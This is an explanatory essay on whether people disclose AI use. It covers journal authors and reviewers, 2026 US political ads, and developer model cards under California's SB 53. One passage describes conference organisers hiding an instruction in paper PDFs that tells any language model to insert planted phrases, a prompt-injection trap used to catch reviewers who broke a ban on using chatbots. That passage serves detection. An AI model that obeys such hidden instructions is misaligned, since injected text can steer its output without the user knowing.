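The largest study of whether these rules work is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He and Bu looked up the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields, and estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

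In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy. Of these, 3,556 required authors to declare AI use, 27 banned AI and two let authors decide whether to declare it. The researchers found no policy for the other 1,529 journals. From 2023 on, the estimated share of AI text grew by an average of about 4% a month in journals with a policy and 6% in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72).

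He and Bu then searched the full text of 164,579 papers for declarations. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76, or about 0.1%, contained a declaration of AI use in writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

The finding about growth is little evidence about honesty, because nearly all the journals that required a declaration allowed AI for writing and editing, so an author could use it freely and still obey. He and Bu accept that the policies may aim to regulate AI use rather than prevent it. The distribution of declarations across journals is a better test. Two thirds of the 76 declarations were in journals with a policy, close to those journals' share of all the journals studied. If journals with and without a policy contributed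 similar numbers of papers on average, having a policy made hardly any difference to whether authors declared.

### How to estimate AI text in bulk

The 40-to-1 ratio depends on an estimate of AI text that does not identify individual AI-written papers. He and Bu used a method from Liang et al. (2025), who estimated the share of AI-modified text at up to 22% in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers and the Nature journals.

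The method relies on the fact that language models favour certain words. Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 11% of abstracts written by AI, and that it appears in 3% of a new batch. If α is the share of the batch that AI wrote, then

0.03 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.11

which gives α = 0.2. He and Bu did this with all the adjectives in a group of abstracts together. For each possible α, they calculated how likely the observed adjectives would be if a share α came from AI and the rest from people, and they kept the α that made those adjectives most likely.

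This cannot prove that an individual author used AI. If the batch contains 10,000 abstracts, 300 of them include "pivotal", of which people wrote 80 and AI wrote 220. Accusing everyone who used the word would wrong 80 authors and miss 1,780 of the 2,000 whose abstracts AI wrote. Checking more words would help, but an abstract contains few adjectives. A program that judged abstracts one by one would be an AI detector, and the errors of such detectors already lead to false accusations against students.

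He and Bu checked their estimates against a list of 110 words typical of AI, a count of words that had become unexpectedly common since 2022, and a commercial detector. The first two correlated strongly with the main estimate (0.94 and 0.98). The detector, which they ran on only 30 abstracts a month, correlated less strongly (0.66). These checks support the upward trend but are weaker evidence for the level of AI use, because two measures that both rise after 2022 will correlate strongly even if one is always twice as high as the other. The word-based methods would also count human writing as AI text if scientists picked up words typical of AI from reading other papers.

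### How solid the 40-to-1 ratio is

Some of the 40 papers may have had nothing to declare. About 63% of the journals that required declarations permitted AI for checking language and grammar, and He and Bu could not distinguish text polished with AI from text written by it. If a journal exempts light editing from declaration, their estimate still counts a polished abstract as AI text, even though its author followed the rule.

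Many of the policies were also new. He and Bu do not know when each one took effect, but nearly 800 more journals began to require declarations between January and October 2025. Since papers often take months to appear, many authors in the sample may have submitted before their journal required a declaration.

He and Bu probably also missed some declarations. They describe the 76 as statements in the methods section or the acknowledgments. Their search patterns included headings for a separate AI declaration, but only those in which "AI" comes before a word such as "declaration". The heading used by *Cancer Cell* begins "Declaration of Generative AI", so the search may have missed it. They also could not see what authors had written in a cover letter or submission system.

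The sample also overrepresented journals where more than three quarters of articles are free to read. These journals published two thirds of the full texts, but only 27% of all the papers from which the sample was drawn. The sample included only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the rate of 0.43% represents at most 19 declarations. With so few cases, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 25 to 70.

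Another possible error would instead make the ratio too low. The method estimates the share of text written by AI, but He and Bu treat it as the share of papers that used AI. A ratio of 40 to 1 and a declaration rate of 0.43% imply that AI wrote about 17% of the text. If AI wrote only half of each abstract it was used for, about 34% of the papers used it, and the ratio is about 80 to 1.

Other counts of published papers found more declarations. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched the text of 1.8 million engineering articles, excluding reference lists, for statements of AI use, and people read every article the search flagged. The share with a statement was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles, or 2.5%. *Lexical Diffusion*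 found them in 28 of 633 articles in the journal *Ophthalmology Science*, or 4.4%.

If 3.7% of authors declare AI use and AI accounts for 17% of the text, the ratio of AI text to declarations is closer to 5 than to 40. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different fields and different parts of 2025. But even at the lower ratio, too few authors declare their AI use.

### Asking on the submission form

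Some medical publishers ask every author about AI during submission. BMJ Group, a British publisher, made the question compulsory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, examined the 25,114 research manuscripts that the group's 49 journals received from that April to November. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. Of these declarations, 87% were for improving the writing, and only 44 were for collecting or analysing data.

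Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, measured declared AI use in 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared using AI in 2.7% of them, and the rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Half of the reported uses were for language and editing.

AI researchers declare AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found statements about AI use in 64% of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

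| Papers | Period | Where authors declared | Share declaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu's sample | Early 2025 | Published paper | 0.43% |
| Engineering articles | 2025 | Published paper | 3.7% |
| *Ophthalmology Science* | January 2024 – May 2026 | Published paper | 4.4% |
| 13 JAMA Network journals | September 2023 – May 2025 | Submission questions | 2.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group journals | April – November 2024 | Submission questions | 5.7% |
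| EMNLP | – | Checklist | 40% |
| ICLR | 2026 conference | Statement in the paper | 64% |

The BMJ rate is about 13 times the highest rate in He and Bu's sample, and the form may explain the difference. Authors can't overlook a compulsory question, and they would have to lie in their answer to hide AI use. The answer also goes to the editors first and may never reach readers.

But the form probably explains only part of the gap. Authors in *Ophthalmology Science* and the engineering articles declared in print, yet their rates are as high as those at the JAMA journals. The rate was highest at ICLR, where reviewers could read the statement in the paper. A form also gives authors little privacy where they most want it, because the editors who see it decide what to publish.

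Asking authors directly may do more than privacy to get them to declare AI use. In the engineering articles, declarations were concentrated at Elsevier, a publisher that asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript. ICLR also required authors to disclose AI use, and threatened to reject papers without review for extensive undisclosed use. AI researchers may also feel less stigma about using AI, as Microsoft's engineers seemed to. To isolate the effect of the form, a journal would have to randomly assign authors to declare AI use on the form or in the manuscript.

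Some evidence suggests that declarations of AI use on submission forms don't all appear in the published papers. At *JAMA Network Open*, 4.1% of submitted manuscripts declared AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that only a small number of the journal's published papers acknowledged it, although a detector flagged 11.2% of those published in March 2025. Editors may also have rejected a larger share of the manuscripts that declared AI use, which could explain part of the difference.

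Declarations of AI use can be common without being useful. An identical statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. It included every detail a reader might expect, including an assurance that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves, but it can hardly have described the use of AI in all 95 accurately.

AlFayyad and colleagues suspect that authors under-report AI use, because surveys find much higher rates. The published version of their study, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), compares the 5.7% with survey figures of 28% to 76%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the surveys count a researcher who used AI once for a literature search as a user, even if AI had no part in a given manuscript. Comparing declared and detected use in the same manuscripts would provide better evidence.

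### Declared and detected use in cancer research

*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* reports the AACR's check of its own journals. Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten of the journals from 2021 to 2024. To measure false alarms, they used the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, of which the detector flagged 40 (0.22%). Among 2024 submissions, it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%) and 10% of methods sections.

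At the earlier error rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be false alarms, too few to affect the overall estimate.

A secondary account by Nair for the editing company Enago, citing *Science*, reports that a detector flagged 36% of abstracts in a set of 7,177 AACR manuscripts for AI use, but only 9% of authors declared it when asked at submission. Nair concludes that about three in four AI users had technically broken the rules.

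The true share could be higher or lower. The detector could not distinguish new text from translation or editing, so some of the flagged authors may have had nothing to declare. But the 9% who declared AI use may not all have been among the 36% flagged. At *JAMA Network Open*, a detector flagged only 40% of the papers that acknowledged AI. If the same were true here, only 3.6 of every 36 flagged manuscripts, or one in ten, would have come with a declaration.

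### Why authors say nothing

He and Bu suggest that authors don't declare AI use because they fear how editors and reviewers will react, are unsure which uses count, or don't know the rules. Times Higher Education put the fear of stigma in its headline, but He and Bu did not ask any authors about their reasons. They support this explanation partly with trust experiments by Schilke and Reimann and by Reif and colleagues, few of which involved scientific papers.

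Avi Staiman, who has trained over 30,000 researchers in using AI responsibly, has asked many of them why they don't declare it. He writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that the main reason they give is fear of a bad reaction, since a single hostile editor or reviewer can block a paper. His company, which edits researchers' manuscripts, is getting more requests to remove signs of AI from texts. His conversations are not a survey, and he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the requests show that some researchers hide their AI use deliberately rather than forgetting to declare it.

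Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were substantially more likely to reject papers without review if the papers contained AI text, wherever the authors worked. *More Versus Better, Part III*, by the Organization Science AI Task Force, reports that editors at *Organization Science* reject most AI-written papers without review. But the task force also considers these papers worse, so the rejections don't show that editors penalise authors for admitting to AI use. In the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, disclosing AI use even made readers trust research abstracts more.

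*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* predicts that authors will conceal AI use most in their most important work, because a declaration stays attached to a paper for as long as people cite it. The BMJ data offer little support for this. AlFayyad and colleagues found no link between how often a journal's authors declared AI use and its impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its articles. *JAMA* had a higher declaration rate (3.1%) than the more specialised *JAMA Dermatology* (1.6%). These comparisons would miss greater concealment in prominent journals if authors also used AI more in papers for them.

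There is good evidence that authors find the rules unclear. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of editors in health professions education, describes published guidance as inconsistent and warns that authors risk their reputations by disclosing inappropriately. One young researcher told Staiman that they don't report AI if it only speeds up a task they could have done themselves, a rule that could excuse almost anything. Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because the term has no clear boundary. Glynn rejects He and Bu's description of silence as a "cautious approach" and says, "I would describe it as a lie."

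If a rule is buried in a journal's instructions, authors may not declare AI use because they don't know about the rule. That can't explain much at the BMJ and JAMA journals, where authors had to answer a question about AI and few said yes. Some may not have realised they had used AI, since Microsoft and other companies now build it into ordinary office software. Others know the rule but also know, as Staiman reports, that publishers rarely check.

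### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Peer reviewers have even less reason to declare AI use, because many journals forbid it. Reviewers declared AI use in no more than 0.9% of reviews at any JAMA Network journal. In late 2023, the AACR journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. Detections of AI text in reviews then fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter but soon began to rise again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8% of reviews. At *Organization Science*, over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement.

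The International Conference on Machine Learning tried to avoid this problem in 2026 by letting reviewers state which of two policies they preferred. One prohibited language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Authors could insist on reviewers who worked under the ban. Neither authors nor other reviewers could see which policy a reviewer had chosen, so choosing the permissive one did not harm a reviewer's reputation. The organisers also warned that they might reject the papers of reviewers who broke their policy.

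To detect reviews written with chatbots, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in its PDF telling any language model to include both in the review. Human readers could not see the instruction. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review usually contained the phrases. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

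A person was extremely unlikely to use both phrases by accident, because the chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion. The organisers also read every flagged review. They estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban across the whole conference.

The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had accepted the ban and used a language model anyway, in 795 reviews. Of these reviewers, 51 did so in more than half their reviews. The group included 398 people who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the 795 reviews, so some papers needed new reviewers.

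The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews written under the permissive policy, so the rate among reviewers who had accepted the ban must be higher. The count also excludes anyone who removed the hidden instruction or rewrote the chatbot's answer, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

Stigma, unclear rules and ignorance don't explain these cases well. The ban was explicit, the reviewers had agreed to it, and the organisers never imposed it on anyone who strongly preferred the other policy. Some reviewers still had a reason to accept the ban, because authors who wanted human-only reviews of their own papers had to be willing to review under the same rule. Others may have meant to follow it but run short of time.

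Reviewers who planned to ask a model to judge a paper or write the review could not declare it under either policy, because even the permissive one prohibited this. But the organisers punished only reviewers under the ban, so a reviewer who intended to cheat would have been safer choosing the permissive policy. Those who were caught had probably broken the rule through carelessness more often than by plan.

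Journals could use the same trick on their reviewers, but not on their authors. It works because the conference supplies the file that the reviewer gives to the chatbot. Authors finish their manuscripts before an editor has a file to send them.

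## Political advertisements

Undisclosed AI use is more likely to be discovered in a campaign ad than in an essay or a paper, at least when the ad shows someone saying things they never said. A politician who appears in a fake video knows at once that the scene never happened, and opponents and reporters watch campaign ads closely, whereas a journal editor can rarely tell whether an author used AI. Even so, most of the AI ads that researchers found in the 2026 American midterm campaign carried no label.

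AI-made political ads were almost new in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks election advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on them in 2024, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that 90% of the AI-made midterm ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

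By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 164 ads that AI had generated or enhanced, on which sponsors had spent just under $80 million. The project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no disclaimer about AI. On average, sponsors spent about $550,000 on an ad without a disclaimer and $350,000 on an ad with one. By 11 October, the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million, and more than 70% of the ads had no disclaimer.

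These figures don't show how many sponsors broke the law, because many of the ads ran where no law required a label at the time. They probably also understate how many AI ads go unlabelled. The researchers can find a labelled ad by searching for the disclaimer, but they find an unlabelled one only if someone reports it or their staff recognise that it used AI.

### Federal and state rules

No federal law requires a disclaimer on political ads that use AI. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in robocalls in 2024, after New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). That September, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI, saying its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating other candidates applied regardless of the technology a campaign used.

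Google introduced a disclosure rule for political ads in November 2023, and Meta followed in January 2024. Both told advertisers to declare realistic images, video or sound that they had made or altered digitally, so these are self-disclosure rules like YouTube's.

Most of the law on deepfakes in political ads comes from the states. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes in June 2026, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these states, 28 require a disclosure. Louisiana, for example, requires a warning on certain ads that falsely depict candidates, and a sponsor who adds one can usually keep running the ad. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a warning.

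Penalties also vary by state. Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election and makes violations a Class A misdemeanor, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). That offense can carry up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000. Wisconsin's 2024 disclaimer law sets a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

Many disclosure laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many cover only ads intended to harm a candidate. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) gives the example of Spencer Pratt, who shared unlabelled AI videos of himself and his opponents in comic-book-style scenes when he ran for mayor of Los Angeles. California law required a label only if he meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters. A campaign can nearly always describe its video as a joke, and a regulator then has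 to prove what the campaign intended.

Courts have narrowed the laws further. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down California's 2024 law against deceptive election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta* because it violated the right to free speech. The law let satirists publish such videos if they added a label as large as the biggest text on the screen. In an earlier ruling, the judge had objected that a label of that size could fill the whole picture. In September 2026, another judge found that Montana's law requiring disclaimers on negative ads with AI content is probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

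### Experiments on labels

In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. They took the disclaimers' wording from Michigan and Florida laws. Michigan's warned that the video was manipulated and showed speech or conduct that never occurred. Florida's said only that generative AI had produced some or all of the video.

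An AI disclaimer made viewers rate the candidate the ad promoted as less trustworthy and less appealing, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Opinions got worse or stayed the same whichever party the candidate belonged to. As many as 37% of participants did not remember seeing anything about AI. If the disclaimer affected only the people who noticed it, its effect on them was up to 1.6 times the average across all participants.

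In attack ads, the label hurt the attacker more than the target. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* quotes Brennen as saying that viewers rated the attacked candidate "more trustworthy, more appealing than the candidate who created the ad". Viewers may dislike any candidate who attacks an opponent, so the stronger evidence is that adding a label increased the damage to the attacker.

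Participants from both parties preferred a disclaimer on every ad that used AI, even for innocuous purposes, although the disclaimers made them think less of the candidates who included them.

A later experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) helps explain where the penalty comes from. The researchers made two versions of an ad for an invented mayoral candidate, with the same script. One contained no AI, and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Some people saw each version with the disclaimer "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and others saw it without the disclaimer.

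Using four groups let the researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the AI. Comparing the two unlabelled ads shows whether viewers respond to the AI voice and face when nobody tells them that AI was used. The effect of the label alone is the difference between responses to the human-made ad with and without it, because nothing else in the ad changes.

AI disclaimers on campaign ads made viewers more sceptical of the message even when the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers recorded their reactions as they watched. When the disclaimer appeared, their approval fell sharply and they began paying closer attention. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed those in small type. People who knew the technology well were less likely to lose trust.

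The AAPC represents the people who have to put these labels on ads, so it has an interest in showing that the labels do harm. Its disclaimer contained the word "manipulated", which would make most viewers suspicious of any video. A disclaimer closer to Florida's might have hurt the candidate less. But the basic result, that a label can lower trust in an ad that contains nothing false, doesn't depend much on the wording. Labels can therefore also hurt campaigns that use AI to generate a background or a handshake.

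The candidates in both experiments were invented, so participants had no loyalty to them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) studied real parties and found no such penalty. In a survey of 1,199 Americans, 68% of responses said that deepfakes attacking an opponent violate campaign norms, and 57% said the same of benign deepfakes. The researchers then told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive AI use by one party's candidates, and told the rest nothing.

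People who read about their own party's deception were more likely to see a violation of norms, but they liked the party as much as before. Independents did not change their ratings either, and further tests ruled out any substantial shift. In a separate experiment, learning about deceptive AI use in campaigns raised support for a complete stop to AI development from 29% to 38%. AI companies may therefore lose more public goodwill from a deceptive ad than the party behind it does.

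The results conflict less than they seem to, because Jungherr and colleagues gave people a short text about a party and showed them no ads, labeled or unlabeled. A label may stop viewers from believing an ad without changing what they think of the party that paid for it. For a real campaign, then, the disclosure penalty may be mainly that the ad is less persuasive.

### Ads from the 2026 campaign

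In Texas, Republicans and their allies made several ads with an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the Senate, showed the AI version reciting social media posts that Talarico had written years earlier. The ad was labelled "AI-generated", according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

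In June a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, released six more ads over several days. In one, Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The group's AI ads about him received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. By October the campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, had shown Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico answered, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

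The Texas ban applied only from 4 October, 30 days before the vote, so it did not cover the ads from March and June, with or without a label. Zelly Martin of the University of Tampa told Tuquero that much of the damage is done by the time such a law takes effect.

A label would also have left out much of what was misleading. In another Citizens for Sanity ad, Talarico rolls out a mat at the border that reads "Everybody is welcome". He had said that the border should have both a welcome mat and "a lock on the door". Viewers would learn from an AI label that Talarico never stood there with a mat, which most could probably guess, but not that he had also called for a lock.

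New York is a clearer test because its law does require campaigns to disclose AI. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a 43-second ad in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walk through a park and discredit themselves. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reports that small text throughout the ad says who paid for it, but nothing mentions AI. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August, but the breach was still only an allegation in late September, less than six weeks before the election.

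In Massachusetts, a Republican candidate for governor used AI to imitate the voice of the Democratic governor, Maura Healey, in an ad with no explicit disclaimer. State law did not require the campaign to label the ad. The Boston radio station WBUR reported on it in February with the phrase "unregulated landscape" in the headline. Imitated voices are also harder for an audience to recognise as AI-generated than video, because they have no visual clues. When The Texas Tribune (2026) examined an AI ad that showed the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt at a polling place, it could point to blurred signs and an oddly folded flag, and it added its own AI label to the picture.

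Some candidates turned to lawyers. About a month before the election, the Wisconsin Democrat Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over his deepfake ads, which she said "undermine our democratic process" (Walker, 2026, *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*). Such a letter has no force unless a court backs it, and a complaint to an elections board does not take an ad off the air while the board considers the complaint.

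### Why campaigns hide or shrink labels

A campaign benefits from an ad before election day, but any fine is likely to come later. By then, a winning candidate can pay it from office, while a losing one has already spent the money and may have no campaign left to protect. Deck's final total is $50 million higher than the count on 11 October. Some of that increase may be older ads the researchers identified late, but regulators had at most three weeks to act on the rest.

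The fines are also small relative to ad budgets. Sponsors spend an average of $550,000 on an ad without a disclaimer. If a label would make such an ad 1% less effective, leaving it off is worth $5,500 to the sponsor. Even if a $1,000 fine were certain, it would deter the sponsor only if the label reduced the ad's effect by less than about 0.2%. The total fine would be larger if a regulator counted every broadcast as a separate violation, but few sponsors would expect a decision on that before the vote.

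Exposure is less of a threat to a campaign than to an employee or a freelancer. The exposure loss T includes the disclosure penalty D only if the audience hears about the AI use, and many voters who see the ad miss the news report about it or hear about it only after voting. For a campaign, T can therefore be smaller than D, in which case the campaign does better by hiding its AI use, even when discovery is certain, unless the fine makes up the difference.

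Where a label is compulsory, a campaign can comply and still avoid most of the penalty from viewers by making the label small. The AAPC's result on type size shows that viewers who don't notice a disclaimer don't rate the candidate lower. A legislature can require large type, but that is open to the objection the judge raised in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

Outside groups also weaken the penalty because viewers can't punish them at the polls. In the New York University experiment, viewers turned against the candidate who ran the attack. When Citizens for Sanity runs the attack instead, Paxton may gain from an ad he did not sponsor. Supporters can have the same effect. Fans made many of the AI videos that Pratt shared, and Jungherr and colleagues note that AI now lets supporters produce nearly professional material without the campaign.

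Tolerant voters don't seem to make campaigns much more open about using AI. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans use AI more because their voters view it more favourably. Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count. More than 70% of all the ads had no disclaimer, so even if every other sponsor's ads lacked one, at least 63% of the Republican ads did too. In the model of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, creators with tolerant audiences declare their AI use. Campaigns may differ because many of these sponsors had no duty to declare anything.

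In a 2026 AAPC survey of political consultants, only 20% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats thought it ethical to produce an ad entirely with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures were 68% and 56%. Most AI ads still carry no label, perhaps because the consultants who make them are less scrupulous than the rest or are following their clients' wishes.

### Whether a label that deters is doing its job

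A voter might see the disclosure penalty as the purpose of the laws, though consultants present it as a defect. If a campaign invents a speech and loses trust when it admits this, the label has given voters information they wanted, and other campaigns have a reason not to do the same. Engadget's writer called the viewers' reaction "a pretty fair response". On this view, the penalty is a problem only if it leads campaigns to hide their use of AI in deceptive ads instead of dropping the ads.

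The argument works well for labels like Michigan's, which apply to speech or conduct that did not occur, but less well for a label on every use of AI. The AAPC's experiment suggests that such a label would also reduce trust in a candidate who used AI only to replace stock footage, and that viewers would not learn from it whether the ad was true. Participants in the New York University experiment nevertheless preferred broad labels. A legislature could meet both concerns by requiring the label to state what AI made, for example that the candidate wrote these posts but never read them on camera.

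The labels may also do little to deter campaigns from running synthetic ads. The Republican Senate committee labelled its Talarico ad and ran it anyway. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that voters may keep a negative feeling about a politician even after they recognise an ad as synthetic. If so, a campaign can comply with the law by labelling its ad and still damage its opponent. The New York University result suggests otherwise, because the attacked candidate came out ahead, but those viewers had no earlier feelings about either candidate for the ad to reinforce.

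### Ads without a label

Once voters get used to labels on some AI ads, they may take the absence of a label as a sign that an ad is real. The best evidence for this comes from a study of news headlines, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020), which put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People believed the headlines with warnings less, but they rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because a missing mark no longer suggested that someone had checked the story.

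Those warnings marked headlines as false, whereas an AI label describes how an ad was made, so the effect on political ads could be weaker. Viewers would be wrong to take a missing label as proof that an ad doesn't use AI. Suppose that one ad in ten uses AI and that sponsors label 30% of those. Of every 100 ads, three carry a label, and seven of the other 97 use AI. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that an ad uses AI only from 10% to about 7%.

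Other researchers worry about the opposite reaction, in which voters stop believing anything. Ridout describes a temptation to say, "I don't know what to believe anymore", and the law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios he is more concerned that politicians can dismiss real footage as a deepfake than that AI will dupe people. Labels could add to this distrust if they remind viewers how common fakes are. In *The (Un)desirable shield*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,373 Americans about warnings on AI disinformation from the 2024 election. Exposure to the warnings was associated with a stronger belief that such material influences both oneself and the public.

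If voters trust unlabelled ads more, every campaign that obeys the labelling rule gives the others more to gain by hiding their AI use. If voters distrust all ads, campaigns gain less by hiding it, but voters also doubt genuine footage from honest campaigns. An honest campaign could attach a signed record from the camera, as photographers can, but this helps only with voters who know to look for one.

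## Model cards and safety reports from AI developers

Outsiders need AI developers to disclose what their models can do and how those models could cause harm. This is less comfortable for developers than disclosing that they use AI, which people already assume. Developers usually publish this information in a model card when they release a model. A typical card describes what the model is for, gives its scores on standard tests and lists its known weaknesses. Longer versions, which many companies call system cards, also describe the dangers the developer tested for, such as the model helping with a cyberattack, and the safeguards it added.

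Researchers proposed model cards and safety reports before any law required them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues as one source of today's documentation standards. Companies then began publishing these documents voluntarily.

### What became compulsory

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of this reporting compulsory. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A safety framework describes how a company tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion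 in damage, in a single incident.

| Document | Who has to produce it | Main contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Danger thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside evaluators | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, by the time they release a new model | Intended uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results | The public |
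| Internal-use summary | The same large developers, normally every three months | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services |

A model card can also serve as the transparency report. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

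California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. If publishing a bad test result would cost such a company 1% of its revenue in lost business, a single fine would not be enough to make publishing the better choice, even if the company were certain to be caught. It would also have to expect a loss of trust if exposed, or fines for several violations.

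A developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to outsiders. Sharing the model with another company mainly for testing does not count as release. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a report on it.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a report on each model, describing how people have used it and are expected to use it, including to develop or check other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) treats these as private reports to regulators, like the internal-use summaries under California's SB 53. It also points out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose.

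### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each company's main model, such as whether the company discloses how much computing power it used to train the model, and gave one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. The companies could then correct the scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

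The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, also did well. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but much of the fall since then comes from changes to the index. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made others stricter. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. Still, some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs revealed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

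| Topic | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and what benefit it brings | 29% |
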